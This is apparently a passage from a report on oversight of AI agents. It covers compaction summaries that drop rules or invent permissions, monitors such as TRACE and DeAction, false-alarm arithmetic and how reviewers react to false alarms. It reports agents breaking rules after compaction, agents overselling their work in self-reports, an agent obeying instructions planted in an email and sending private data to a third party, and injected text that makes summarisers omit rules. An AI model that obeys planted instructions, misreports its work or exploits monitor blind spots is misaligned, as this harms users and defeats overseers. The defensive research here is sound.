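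A simpler protection is to keep some of the original text. In *CyberEvolver* (2026), which describes cybersecurity agents that revise their own methods, the summariser can mark a tool result as important, and software then attaches the raw result to the summary. This helps only if the summariser marks the result, and it might not have marked entry 215.

### Invention

A summary can also add false information. In another of Slipstream's examples, an agent had identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary named somebody else, and the agent pursued the wrong lead from then on.

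For a reviewer, invented permissions and restrictions are especially troublesome. An invented permission can hide a violation, while an invented restriction can make a harmless action look like one and cause a false alarm. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured both in the summaries that agents write for themselves at compaction. The agents worked on artificial office and coding tasks, and a separate ledger recorded what they were allowed to do. In the main test on new tasks, two small open models produced these errors:

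| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an unsupported restriction | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Summaries with an unsupported permission | 0.1% | 1.3% |

These rates are probably too low. Two AI readers confirmed the errors, but they read only summaries that a simple program had already flagged. Two people who checked a sample found errors more often than the AI readers did.

One defence against invented details is to forbid them explicitly. *GenMem* (2026), a memory system for agents, instructs its summariser not to invent tools, sources, calculations or evidence. If a session contains only a final answer, the summariser must mark it as having little evidence instead of describing a procedure that nobody observed. The summariser might still invent details despite these instructions, so pointers to the log are still necessary.

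### Lost order and lost authorisation

Whether an action was acceptable can depend on the order of events. "A colleague approved the change and the agent pushed it" could describe a proper review or an approval given an hour after the push. CyberEvolver's summariser keeps the step numbers. It summarises the log in chunks, with a preview of the preceding chunk for context, and software then merges the results by step number. Where a step is missing, the software inserts a placeholder so the reader can see the gap.

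*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes DeAction, a monitor that checks each action of a computer-using agent before it happens. To preserve the order of events, a model writes a short description after each step of what the agent did and what changed on the screen. DeAction reads these descriptions in place of old screenshots. In a test on 2,264 labelled actions, its best version had a precision of 90% and a recall of 77%, compared with 61% and 74% for an earlier method, Task Shield, with the same underlying model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the summaries, because DeAction also analyses actions differently. Nearly half of the test actions were off-task, so precision would be lower in ordinary use, where off-task actions are rarer.

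Writing the summary step by step also has a drawback, because the description of entry 215 can't take into account the agent's later use of the token.

Summaries easily lose what an agent is authorised to do, because rules usually appear early and have little to do with the task in progress. In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. None of the seven models broke the rule when they could see the full history, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of trials. The violations came from summaries that omitted the rule. In a detailed check on five of the models, agents broke the rule 38% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the summary kept it.

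As Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. The effect was far worse for company-specific rules than for general safety norms, which models tend to follow without a reminder. The central rule in the token session is company-specific.

The remedy in *Governance Decay* is to have software store the rules word for word and reinsert them after each compaction, so that they don't depend on the summariser. This adds about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in the main experiment, although Chen reports that simple versions still fail in some harder tests. The result is another reason for a session report to quote the ticket instead of paraphrasing it.

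A summary needs to record any later changes to a permission as well as the original permission. In one of Chu's examples, Ben Mehta approved the renaming of a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later, but the agent's summary said he had approved it on a condition. With that summary, the agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. It never renamed the folder when Chu replaced the sentence about his approval with neutral text.

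Across two sets of such cases, replacing false permissions cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and agents with the full history took none. Chu combined the two sets only after seeing the results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Adding the true permissions to a summary only partly counteracted a false approval left in it. A summary should therefore state which permissions were in force at each important action, and any statement that conflicts with them must be removed.

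### The agent's account repeated as fact

An agent often describes its own work, and a summariser may repeat what it wrote. If a summary of the token session includes "fixed and reviewed" without the quotation marks, a reader cannot tell that the agent was the only source for the claim. This hazard is common, since Transluce found overselling in about a third of the public coding sessions it studied.

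Summaries can present guesses as facts in the same way. Chu traced 64 unsupported restrictions from an early set of tasks and found that 46 followed earlier reasoning in which the agent had connected the restricted action with approval. That reasoning was often tentative, such as "Before publishing, I might need approval", but it became a requirement in the summary.

The agents' standing instructions had included only the sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one stating that approval was needed only where the rules or the user's request required it. In a later test on new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still asked for the approvals they needed. Similar wording might help a monitor's summariser, provided the company has written down all its requirements.

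GenMem's summariser has separate fields for what happened, the evidence for it, and signs of success. Unless the result is known to be correct, the summariser must write that there is no verified success. A session summary could likewise separate the agent's claims from tool results and attribute each claim to the agent.

Another approach is to summarise a session without prose. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tools that behave normally until an agent trusts them. Its monitor, VISTA-Guard, condenses a session mainly into counts of events, such as warnings and cases where a tool returned a different object from the one expected. It adds the settings of the action the agent is about to take. The harm may be visible only when the counts and settings are combined.

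In tests on cases similar to its training data, the best version accepted 4.2% of malicious actions and rejected 5.0% of harmless ones. On less familiar cases, a score combining both kinds of error fell from 84 to 57, where 100 is perfect. Counts leave little room for an agent's flattering description of its work. But they cover only what the designers thought to count, so unlike Anthropic's open-ended summaries, they cannot find unforeseen harm.

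### Planted instructions

A summariser that reads the whole log is exposed to any instructions outsiders have planted in web pages, emails or files. *Governance Decay* tested whether text in a tool's output could make a summariser leave out a rule. A fixed wording failed on some models, but a refined one worked on every model tested.

Storing rules separately from the summary limits the damage, because the summariser cannot delete them. In the main experiment, agents with stored rules committed no violations even under attack. As another safeguard, DeAction checks the current screen for planted instructions before judging an action. Anthropic keeps the exact wording of its first summarising prompt secret to make attacks harder, which is sensible but weak protection by itself. Its reviewers also read a random sample of interactions, which helps because a manipulated summary cannot affect which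 interactions are selected.

### TRACE: reading the log with a compressed guide

A monitor that reads the entire log avoids the losses of summarising, but it can still be unreliable on long sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on artificial sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this.

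Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine compression with the full log. Their system shares its name with the logging tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* but is unrelated to it. It has two parts, both built from the same language model:

1. The Compressor reads the whole trajectory, followed by 16 trainable markers. As the model processes the text, each marker can draw on any part of the trajectory. The result is 16 lists of numbers that represent the evidence of risk.
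2. The Reader takes the original trajectory with those 16 lists attached to the end. Its final internal state is another list of numbers, *h*. The system multiplies *h* by a set of trained weights, *w*, and converts the result into a probability that the session is unsafe: *p* = σ(*w*·*h*), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Each training example is labelled only as safe or unsafe, with no marks showing which steps are important. The Compressor therefore has to learn what to keep based on whether the final verdicts are right. The Reader still has the original text, so details that the Compressor drops are not lost.

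Hong and colleagues use three patterns to describe why long sessions are hard to judge, which they call evidence regimes:

- **Sparse** evidence consists of no more than three telling passages in a long, harmless context. In one example, a few late passages in a body of ordinary medical advice reveal a plan to fake a fever.
- **Delayed** evidence connects an early clue with a consequence at least four turns later.
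- **Compositional** evidence consists of passages that are harmless separately but unsafe together.

The table compares TRACE with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a whole model on the same labels, and with MAGE, which keeps a short written memory and updates it as the session proceeds. It gives accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, with recall in brackets.

| | Sparse | Delayed | Compositional |
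|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57% (45%) | 54% (39%) | 52% (35%) |
| MAGE | 61% (50%) | 52% (36%) | 50% (33%) |
| TRACE | 70% (61%) | 71% (63%) | 70% (61%) |

TRACE beats MAGE by about 9 percentage points on sparse evidence and by about 20 on the other two patterns. This fits the explanation that a running memory discards early clues before their importance is clear. But TRACE still missed almost 40% of the unsafe cases. The test also excluded cases that mixed the patterns. The token session mixes all three, because few entries matter, the agent finds the token long before using it, and neither opening a file nor pushing a change is alarming in itself.

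On three other collections of agent sessions, TRACE had the highest accuracy with each of four underlying models. With one of them, Qwen3-8B, it reached 92% on the ASSEBench collection, against 83% for MAGE. The gain was smaller on R-Judge, where sessions average only two or three turns and there is little to compress. TRACE scored 93.4% there and MAGE 92.6%.

In a separate test of context length, the share of cases handled safely fell only from 79% to 76% for TRACE, but from 78% to 55% for MAGE, as the context grew to more than 8,000 words. The passages in that test were sorted from most to least relevant, an order that real logs do not follow.

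The experiments capped the raw trajectory at 32,000 tokens, so none of them tested sessions close to 100,000 tokens. TRACE also used about twice as much memory as ordinary fine-tuning. It can help people decide which sessions to review, but they cannot read its compressed evidence, so it cannot replace a written report.

### Where TRACE goes wrong

Hong and colleagues also examined examples of TRACE's mistakes and attribute most misses to harm that lies in the connection between steps. In one case, a user asked an agent to read an email. The email contained an instruction to find the user's future flight and send a summary to another address, and the agent obeyed. Looking up a flight and sending an email are ordinary actions. The violation was sending private information to a third party on an instruction the user had not given.

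TRACE also missed a session in which an agent, at the user's request, searched a medical system for patients with Huntington's disease and emailed their details to a doctor. TRACE apparently classed this as routine office work. Nothing in the session showed that the agent had checked whether the doctor was entitled to the records or whether email was a secure way to send them.

The false alarms came mostly from language associated with security. One user asked for an automatic rule to disarm a home alarm when their phone joined the home Wi-Fi. TRACE flagged the session as unsafe, although the user had requested the rule. Another user asked an agent to analyse a file that turned out to contain a web shell, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a server. The agent only read the file and identified it correctly, but TRACE flagged that session too. A human reviewer could make the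 same mistake if a summary mentioned "a web shell" but left out that the agent had only read the file.

The paper gives examples rather than counts, so it does not show how common each kind of error is. Some of the labels are also debatable. The benchmark labels disarming the alarm as safe because the user authorised it. In another session, a user explicitly asked an agent to create a digital collectible, and the agent did so, spending cryptocurrency. The benchmark labels that session unsafe, so when TRACE classified it as safe, the researchers recorded a miss. A reviewer who gave more weight to the user's request might have agreed with TRACE.

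## Why most alerts are false when misconduct is rare

A better monitor would avoid some of TRACE's false alarms. But when harmful sessions are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts, because the small share of harmless sessions it flags by mistake outnumbers the harmful sessions it catches.

### Working out precision

The invented fleet runs 10,000 sessions a day, of which 5 are harmful. Suppose its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On an average day, it correctly flags 4.5 of the 5 harmful sessions and wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,995 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 4.5 ÷ 104.5, or about 4%. A reviewer has to go through about 23 alerts, on average, to find one harmful session.

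At 15 minutes an alert, reviewing a day's alerts takes about 26 hours, more than three people can do in eight-hour shifts. At the ten minutes assumed earlier, it still takes more than 17 hours. At that faster pace, one reviewer can read 48 alerts in a shift. If those are picked at random, they will include on average only about two of the 4.5 harmful sessions the monitor caught.

The general formula uses the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*:

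precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged. This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the chance that a harmful session is flagged into the chance that a flagged session is harmful.

The table applies the formula to the fleet, with recall fixed at 90%.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision | Review time a day, at 15 minutes an alert |
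|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.9% | 126 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 4.3% | 26 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 31% | 3.6 hours |
| 0.045% | 4.5 | 50% | 2.2 hours |
| 0.01% | 1 | 82% | 1.4 hours |

The monitor in the first row has the same recall and false-positive rate as the one in the earlier 200-session test, where precision was about 95%. Only the base rate has changed, from one session in two to one in 2,000.

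Half of all alerts are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal. This requires a false-positive rate of *b* × *r* ÷ (1 − *b*), or about 0.045%, which is one false alarm in roughly 2,200 harmless sessions. Better recall hardly improves precision. If the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate caught every harmful session, its precision would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Halving its false-positive rate instead would raise precision to 8.3%.

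The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate. At 1.9%, the rate of severe monitor evasion that Transluce found in public coding sessions, the same monitor would have a precision of 64%. At 0.1%, the rate of severe overselling in Transluce's own sessions, it would have a precision of 8%. A company therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how often its agents cause the kind of harm that a monitor is meant to detect.

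A low base rate also makes the absence of an alert look more informative than it is. When this monitor does not flag a session, there is a 99.995% chance that the session is harmless, but that chance was already 99.95% before the monitor read it.

### Axelsson's argument

The argument comes from computer security, where Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied it to software that looks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging evidence without considering how rare the thing in question is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

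He then imagines a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only 20 of the million records are evidence of an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are true. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the figure falls only to 58%. But if the detector wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are true, even with perfect recall.

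Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He compared his requirement with published test results and found that several systems had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. At those rates, between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been true. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption and called for measurements to replace it. The fleet's rate of one harmful session in 2,000 is also an assumption.

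### How errors add up over a session

The 1% in the fleet example is a rate per session. A monitor that judges each tool call separately needs a far lower rate per call, as the earlier calculation for Anthropic's classifier showed. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls, and an error on one call doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. The chance that it judges all 200 calls in a harmless session correctly is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%. It therefore flags about 18% of harmless sessions at least once, or about 1,800 sessions a day.

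For a false-positive rate of *p* per call and *n* calls, the formula is:

false-positive rate per session = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To get the session rate down to 0.045%, this monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 440,000.

Harm is also rarer when counted by call. If each of the five harmful sessions contains three harmful calls, only 15 of the day's two million calls are harmful. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor raises about 2,000 false flags a day, so even if it catches all 15 harmful calls, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

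Real errors are seldom independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that for any pattern of errors, the session rate is between *p* and *n* × *p*, which here means between 0.1% and 20%. It is at the lower limit when the monitor wrongly flags either every call in a session or none, and at the upper limit when no session contains more than one error.

Most monitors probably flag between 0.1% of harmless sessions and the 18% expected with independent errors, because similar calls tend to cause the same mistake. An agent repairing a login page may open dozens of files that mention passwords, and a monitor that wrongly flags one may flag them all. If the 200 calls form 20 groups of ten, and the monitor is either right about every call in a group or wrong about every call, it flags about 2% of harmless sessions.

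Correlated errors also put more flags into each wrongly flagged session. A reviewer may take ten flags for ten separate pieces of evidence when they all come from the same mistake.

Independent errors can also make a monitor's recall look better than it is. If a monitor flags 18% of harmless sessions by accident, it will also flag about 18% of harmful ones because of calls unconnected with the harm. In the token session, it might flag a routine file read. That alert counts as true, but a reviewer who looks only at the file read will find nothing wrong and may close the alert.

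Gao points out that a company can't learn how a monitor's errors cluster within a session by testing it on more single calls. The company has to test the monitor on whole sessions, and count a session as flagged if the monitor flags any part of it.

### What share of alerts is false in practice

Security teams have the longest records. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), studied the SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They analysed 115 million network alerts from April 2018 to July 2022, and compared them with the centre's own reports on successful attacks. The alerts arrived at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. They break down as follows:

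- About 0.01% were associated with true attacks, in which an attacker broke into a system or did damage.
- At least 27% came from attempted attacks that failed.
- About 49% were benign triggers, which the centre could safely ignore.

The SOC has nine members. If each reviewed 48 alerts a day, they would get through 432, less than 2% of even the lower daily figure. Since 2020, software has handled some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the address that triggered them.

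The 0.01% is a share of alerts, and one attack can cause many alerts. In November 2021, an attacker took over a database server at the centre and used it to attack other machines. The server's attempts to log in elsewhere set off 1,069 alerts. The reports record only 11 successful attacks in the whole period, or two to three a year.

Whether the failed attempts are false alarms depends on the definition. Failed attempts by strangers on the internet are mostly noise to a network team looking for break-ins, but an attempt matters much more to a company monitoring its own agents. If the agent in the token session had tried to push with the token and the server had refused, there would have been no damage, but the company would still want to know. By that standard, at least 27% of the centre's alerts would be true.

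Yang and colleagues also found that network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks. They caution that the data come from a single SOC. The centre runs an unusually open network, which researchers elsewhere can reach, so its mix of alerts may differ from that of an ordinary company.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) first counted how many alerts were false in four combinations of agent monitor and test collection. (They are a different team from the one behind *Trust No Tool*.) Their main purpose was to develop a way to sort likely false alarms from the rest.

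| Test collection | Monitor | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5 | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
| ATBench | Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |

These shares are well below the 96% in the fleet example because harm is far more common in the tests, not necessarily because the monitors are better. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 503 safe and 497 unsafe sessions, so the base rate is almost 50%. Yan and colleagues do not give the corresponding split for TraceSafe.

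They also tested the older AgentDoG monitor from the TraceSafe rows on a third collection, Agent-SafetyBench. Only 213 of its 2,427 alerts there (9%) were false, compared with 45% on TraceSafe. If each of the 1,400 test cases produced one session in each of three runs, there were 4,200 sessions, and the 2,214 true alerts mean that at least 53% of them were unsafe. The same monitor's precision can therefore vary widely depending on the sessions it checks.

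Li and colleagues report precision and recall for 17 models on ATBench. We can calculate each model's false-positive rate from these figures and the numbers of safe and unsafe sessions in the benchmark, then apply that rate to the fleet.

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on ATBench | 68.5% | 79.3% | 85.7% |
| Recall on ATBench | 87.1% | 71.0% | 3.8% |
| False-positive rate (calculated) | 40% | 18% | 0.6% |
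| False alerts a day in the fleet | about 4,000 | about 1,800 | about 60 |
| Precision in the fleet | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The last two rows show how the base rate affects precision, but they are not a forecast. Li and colleagues made safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios, and in some of the safe ones the agent meets a danger and handles it correctly. Most sessions in a real fleet involve no danger, so a monitor would probably flag a smaller share of them. But ATBench sessions average only nine turns, and a session with 200 calls gives a monitor more chances to make a mistake. Newer models may also do better than the ones in the table. Li and colleagues say that ATBench tests monitors and does not measure how often deployed agents behave unsafely.

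### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Since published precision does not carry over, a company has to measure false alarms on its own sessions. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can turn a sample of harmless sessions into a threshold with a known limit on false alarms. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Collect *n* harmless sessions that played no part in training the monitor.
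2. Give each session one score, namely the highest that the monitor gave to any of its steps.
3. Choose a target false-positive rate, α. Multiply α by *n* + 1 and round down to a whole number, *k*.
4. Use the *k*th highest score as the threshold, and raise an alert for any new session that scores above it.

With 999 harmless sessions and a target of 1%, for example, *k* is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

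*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a robotics paper, explains why this works. If a new harmless session comes from the same source as the sample, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Its chance of landing above the *k*th-highest score is *k* ÷ (*n* + 1), which is no more than α. Using one score per session also avoids compounding, because the way errors cluster among the 200 calls no longer matters.

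The rule can set a threshold only if *k* is at least 1, which requires a minimum number of harmless sessions. For a target of 0.045%, the minimum is about 2,200. With that many sessions, the threshold is the highest score among them.

This guarantee holds only on average over many possible samples. A particular sample may contain no high-scoring harmless sessions, which makes the threshold too low. If the threshold is the top score among *m* harmless sessions, the true false-positive rate exceeds α only when none of the *m* sessions came from the highest-scoring fraction α of all harmless sessions. For independent sessions, the chance of this is (1 − α)ᵐ, or about 37% with 2,200 sessions and a target α of 0.045%.

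*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes both this average guarantee and a stricter one, which limits the chance of getting a bad threshold. By Gao's formula for the stricter guarantee, a company needs about 6,660 independent harmless sessions to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is no higher than 0.045%.

The fleet produces that many sessions in less than a day, but reviewers have to check that they are harmless. When the threshold is the highest harmless score, they don't have to read every session. They can start with the highest-scoring one and work down until they reach a harmless one. A random sample of 2,200 sessions from the fleet has about a two-in-three chance of including a harmful one. If nobody checks and that session has the highest score, it becomes the threshold, and the monitor won't flag anything less blatant.

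### When behaviour shifts

The guarantee holds only while new sessions resemble the sample. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that if someone shuffled the old and new harmless sessions together, their scores would not help anyone tell the old from the new.

This condition can easily fail in a fleet. Suppose the company installs a new version of the agent that opens configuration files more often. Harmless sessions now get higher scores, and if 1% of them cross the old threshold, false alerts rise from about 4.5 a day to 100 without any increase in harm. If a new version instead writes in a way that lowers all scores, the problem is harder to notice, because harmful sessions may fall below the threshold while reviewers see only a welcome drop in alerts.

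*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets thresholds for robots in this way. It warns that the guarantee does not strictly hold once operators change their behaviour or hardware wears out, and recommends adjusting or refitting the threshold during long deployments. For a fleet of agents, a new model, tool or kind of task would be a reason to do so.

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) shows how far a calibrated rule can miss its target. Its rules limit a different error, accepting an agent's run even though something in it has failed. The target was to keep these accepted failures to at most 8% of runs. In one test, software had to find the passage that answered a question, and the researchers then made the right passage harder to find. Accepted failures reached 32% of runs under a rule based only on the final answer's score.

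A rule that scored the whole trajectory kept accepted failures close to zero, but it intervened in 68% of runs. Much of the difference came from what the rules could observe, since a confident answer can hide a poor search. Most of the experiments were simulations or simplified tasks. Still, Opoku and Banahene make the general point that once conditions have changed, no method can certify the old error rate, including a false alarm rate, without some assumption about how the new conditions relate to the old ones. They recommend reporting how much conditions have changed and collecting new calibration runs when the old ones no longer resemble current use.

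### Tests of calibrated monitors

Schirmer and colleagues tested simple calibrated thresholds on maths answers and on conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a model. False alarms stayed within the targets. Detection depended on the model that supplied the scores. It was close to 100% on a dataset that the scoring model was specially trained for, but below 80% on conversations scored by Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety model. The tests used single answers and chats, which are much simpler than agent sessions.

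Results on agents are less encouraging. Gao tested monitors on an agent that had just read a tool result containing an attacker's instructions. The monitors predicted whether the agent would obey by using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Each test case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of its safe attempts.

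One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful example had a 92% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1. But at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful cases and considers the test too small to be conclusive.

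A high AUROC can hide this kind of failure because it covers every possible threshold, including many that would produce far too many alerts to review. When harm is rare, only the top of the ranking matters, and a monitor that ranks most sessions correctly may still give its highest scores to a few harmless ones.

In another of Gao's tests, on web tasks, calibration had only 23 independent harmless cases. A 10% limit on false alarms with 95% confidence requires 29, so the procedure set no threshold. The monitors did better on two tasks that involved classifying requests rather than agents' actions. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, they caught 64% and 72% of the target cases.

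*PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that warns when an agent's task is heading for failure. With a target of 10% false alarms, 25 of 48 test runs produced no alerts. The monitor sorted sessions into a few risk levels, and in those runs so many successful sessions reached the top level that alerting on that level alone would have exceeded the target. The monitor worked best on the τ²-Bench benchmark, where one version caught 84% of failures with 8.8% false alarms. Another version slightly exceeded the target, with 11.2% false alarms. On two other benchmarks, the monitor never caught more than about a third of failures.

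The target false-positive rates in these tests were 5% or higher. In the fleet, a 5% rate means 500 false alerts a day. Even the successful results are far above the 0.045% needed for half of all alerts to be true.

### Why fewer false alarms need not mean a better monitor

Raising fewer alerts is an easy way to reduce false alarms. The runs in *PrefixGuard* that raised no alerts had no false alarms, but they also caught nothing.

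Axelsson explains the comparison with an ROC curve, a graph that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. A monitor that flags sessions by tossing a coin catches half the harmful ones and wrongly flags half the harmless ones. With a biased coin, both shares might be 10% or 90%, but they are always equal, so these monitors all lie on the graph's diagonal. A useful monitor has to lie above it. Moving down the diagonal reduces false alarms but doesn't make the monitor better at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones.

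Some real monitors are close to the diagonal. One developer reported that its agent monitor blocked 50.0% of harmful sessions and 48.8% of the corresponding harmless ones. In the fleet, a monitor with those rates would raise almost 4,900 false alerts a day, and its precision would be 0.051%, barely above the base rate of 0.05%. If the company discarded nine in ten alerts at random, false alerts would fall to about 490 a day without any improvement in precision, and recall would fall from 50% to 5%.

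Raising the threshold is better than discarding alerts at random only if harmful sessions tend to score higher. Yan and colleagues found true and false alerts mixed throughout the monitors' score rankings, so no threshold would have separated them cleanly.

Precision on its own can mislead in the same way. Llama Guard 3 had the highest precision of the models Li and colleagues tested, but it missed 96% of unsafe sessions. In the fleet, it would catch about one harmful session every five days, while the monitors with lower precision would catch several a day among thousands of false alerts.

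A fair comparison must therefore consider both kinds of error. Schirmer and colleagues held the false-alarm rate constant and compared recall for two ways of scoring maths answers. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, a separate checking model caught more than 90% of wrong answers, while the answering model's own confidence scores caught about half. Gao instead assigns a value to each harmful case caught and a penalty to each false alarm, then chooses the threshold that best balances the two.

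By that calculation, a monitor with low precision may still be worth having. In the fleet example, reviewers spend just under six hours on 23 alerts to find one harmful session. That is a reasonable amount of time for catching a leak of customer data, provided they examine the last alert as carefully as the first.

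## How reviewers respond to false alarms

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to respond more slowly, check everything twice or stop looking. Most of the evidence comes from simulated flight tasks, air traffic control and network security. Very little comes from people who review agent sessions, so the evidence can only suggest how those reviewers might respond.

### Compliance and reliance

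Researchers who study warning systems distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. Someone who reviews agent sessions complies with the alarm by investigating alerts, and relies on it by leaving unflagged sessions unread.

A perfectly rational reviewer would base compliance and reliance on different facts. Compliance would depend on precision, so false alarms would reduce it. Reliance would depend on how often unflagged sessions are harmful, so misses would reduce it. In the fleet example, about 4% of alerts are true and about one unflagged session in 20,000 is harmful, so this reviewer would doubt every alert and still leave the unflagged sessions alone.

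*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people treat the two separately. In the experiment, 32 students did two tasks at once. They held a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range. After some practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

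One group worked without help. The other three each had an aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. Two of these aids were right in only 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
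| Missed failures | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time when a true alarm sounded | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Share of true alarms accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |

False alarms clearly harmed compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still accepted most of its true alarms, but they took about four times as long to respond as students with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Misses did not harm compliance, since students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid.

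Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well students held the target before any alarm or failure, since students who trusted the aid to report failures could give the joystick their full attention. Average tracking error was 182 with the miss-prone aid and 243 with the false-alarm-prone one, compared with 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The difference between the two faulty aids could be due to chance. But students with the false-alarm-prone aid did clearly worse than those with the perfect aid, even in trials with no alarm and no failure. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so they had no reason to watch the gauge while it was silent.

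In this experiment, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the effect on reliance. Frequent alarms may be distracting. Students may have looked at the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alarm. Or they may have noticed false alarms more than misses and decided that the aid was generally unreliable. If the last explanation is right, it matters for agent monitoring, because a reviewer learns that an alarm was false when closing it but may never hear about a harmful session the monitor missed. Reviewers could then put too little trust in a noisy monitor that misses few harmful sessions and too much in a quiet one that misses many.

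The groups had only eight students each, and one student's results were dropped. Other experiments found roughly similar results. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the gaze of people flying simulated drones. Those with many false alarms looked more at the gauges and less at their other tasks. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler also found that false alarms affected reliance, while misses did not affect compliance. But in some experiments reliance and compliance were largely independent, and in others misses slightly reduced compliance too.

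The stakes may also matter. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017) proposes that trust explains people's dependence on an alarm only when they face an obvious choice and some risk. A student who misjudges a gauge loses part of a small bonus, while a responder may have to explain to the whole company why they wrongly delayed a software release, or account for more serious harm if they wrongly let it go out.

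### Crying wolf and probability matching

In the "cry wolf" effect, earlier false alarms cause people to respond late to true ones or not at all. Dixon's students showed mostly delay, since they rejected only 7% of true alarms. Delay may matter little in a review after the session, but it matters a great deal if the agent is still running or the release goes out in an hour.

Alahmadi and colleagues describe a true alarm that staff ignored. In 2013, attackers installed software on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A $1.6 million detection tool raised an alarm, and the company's security centre in Bangalore passed it to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the tool, but this case alone is not enough to tell whether false alarms were the reason.

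Another pattern is probability matching, in which people act on alarms about as often as the alarms are true. If 75% of alarms are true, they act on about 75% of all alarms. If they choose that 75% at random, they make the right decision only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). They would be right 75% of the time if they acted on every alarm.

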